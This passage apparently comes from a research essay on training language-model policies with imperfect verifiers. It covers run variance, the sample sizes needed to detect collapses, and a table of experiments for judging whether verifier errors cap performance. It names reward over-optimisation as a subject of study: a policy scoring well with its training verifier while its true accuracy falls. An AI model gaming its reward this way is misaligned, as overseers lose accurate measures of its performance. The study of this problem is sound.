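The same problem affects the claim by Arunkumar and colleagues that some degraded rewards do no harm. One such reward could not distinguish between related facts. Two runs with it ended at 0.844 and 0.806, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 for the exact reward. The degraded reward's average is almost 0.05 lower, but two runs per reward are too few to tell whether the loss is real.

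Repeated runs also show how much outcomes vary, which an average alone does not. In the ten runs of *Wrong the Same Way* where all questions shared one accepted mistake, the final share of wrong rewarded responses ranged from 2% to 56%. The average was above the starting level, but the median was below it. Detecting rare collapses takes even more runs. If three runs finish without a collapse, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a collapse.

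### What a decisive experiment would need

An experiment could compare training runs that start with the same error rates but different kinds of errors: fresh random flips, wrong answer keys, or triggers that the policy can learn. The differences could be large, since in *Wrong the Same Way* two fixes that removed equally many verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. The false positive rate will drift once training starts, so the experimenters should match it across runs on the untrained policy's responses and then track it.

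To test the effect of scale, researchers would train several sizes from each of several model families. They would train each model on a common set of questions and, separately, on questions chosen to give every model the same starting accuracy. The second set would show whether size matters for reasons other than larger models producing more correct responses. Measuring how the loss from imperfect verification differs between two sizes takes more runs than measuring the loss at one size. If runs varied as much as Plesner and colleagues' did, estimating that difference to within one point would take about 27 runs in each of four conditions, or 108 in total.

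Tests also have to measure performance independently of the training reward. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, recommends scoring responses with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers not used to train the policy. A policy that has only learned to score well with its training verifier should score poorly with the panel.

But a panel can make the same mistakes as the training verifier. On medical answers graded by human experts, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored 80.5 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with the experts, and their strong training grader scored 80.2. The small gap between that grader and the panel during training could partly reflect shared mistakes. An exact oracle avoids this problem, but where none exists, people would need to check a random sample of the responses that both the verifier and the panel accept.

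In the table, a clean run is one with a faultless verifier, and the margin is the largest unimportant loss, set in advance.

| Reading of "fundamental barrier" | Finding that would count for it | Finding that would count against it | Experiment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: policies learn nothing useful unless the verifier is nearly perfect | At error rates of a few per cent, policies gain no more than they do with coin-toss or format-only rewards | Policies from several families keep most of the clean gain at J = 0.7, however the errors are arranged | Matched error rates with different structures, in several sizes and model families |
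| Ceiling: the final level is permanently lower | After both runs level off, the faulty one stays behind by more than the margin, and improves when a faultless verifier takes over | With more steps, the faulty run comes within the margin of the clean one | Training well past the plateau without a KL penalty, then a switch to the faultless verifier |
| Cost: the same level takes longer to reach | Faulty runs reach every accuracy that clean runs reach, after a measurable multiple of the steps | Some of these accuracies remain out of reach even with many times the clean budget | Steps needed to reach several preset accuracies, measured at several model sizes with the same errors |
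| Over-optimisation: true performance rises and then falls | With verifiers in ordinary use, the oracle reward falls from its peak by more than the margin while the verifier's reward keeps rising | At least 59 long runs per setting show no such fall | Long runs at several sizes with unmodified verifiers, and an independent oracle that scores every response but never affects training |
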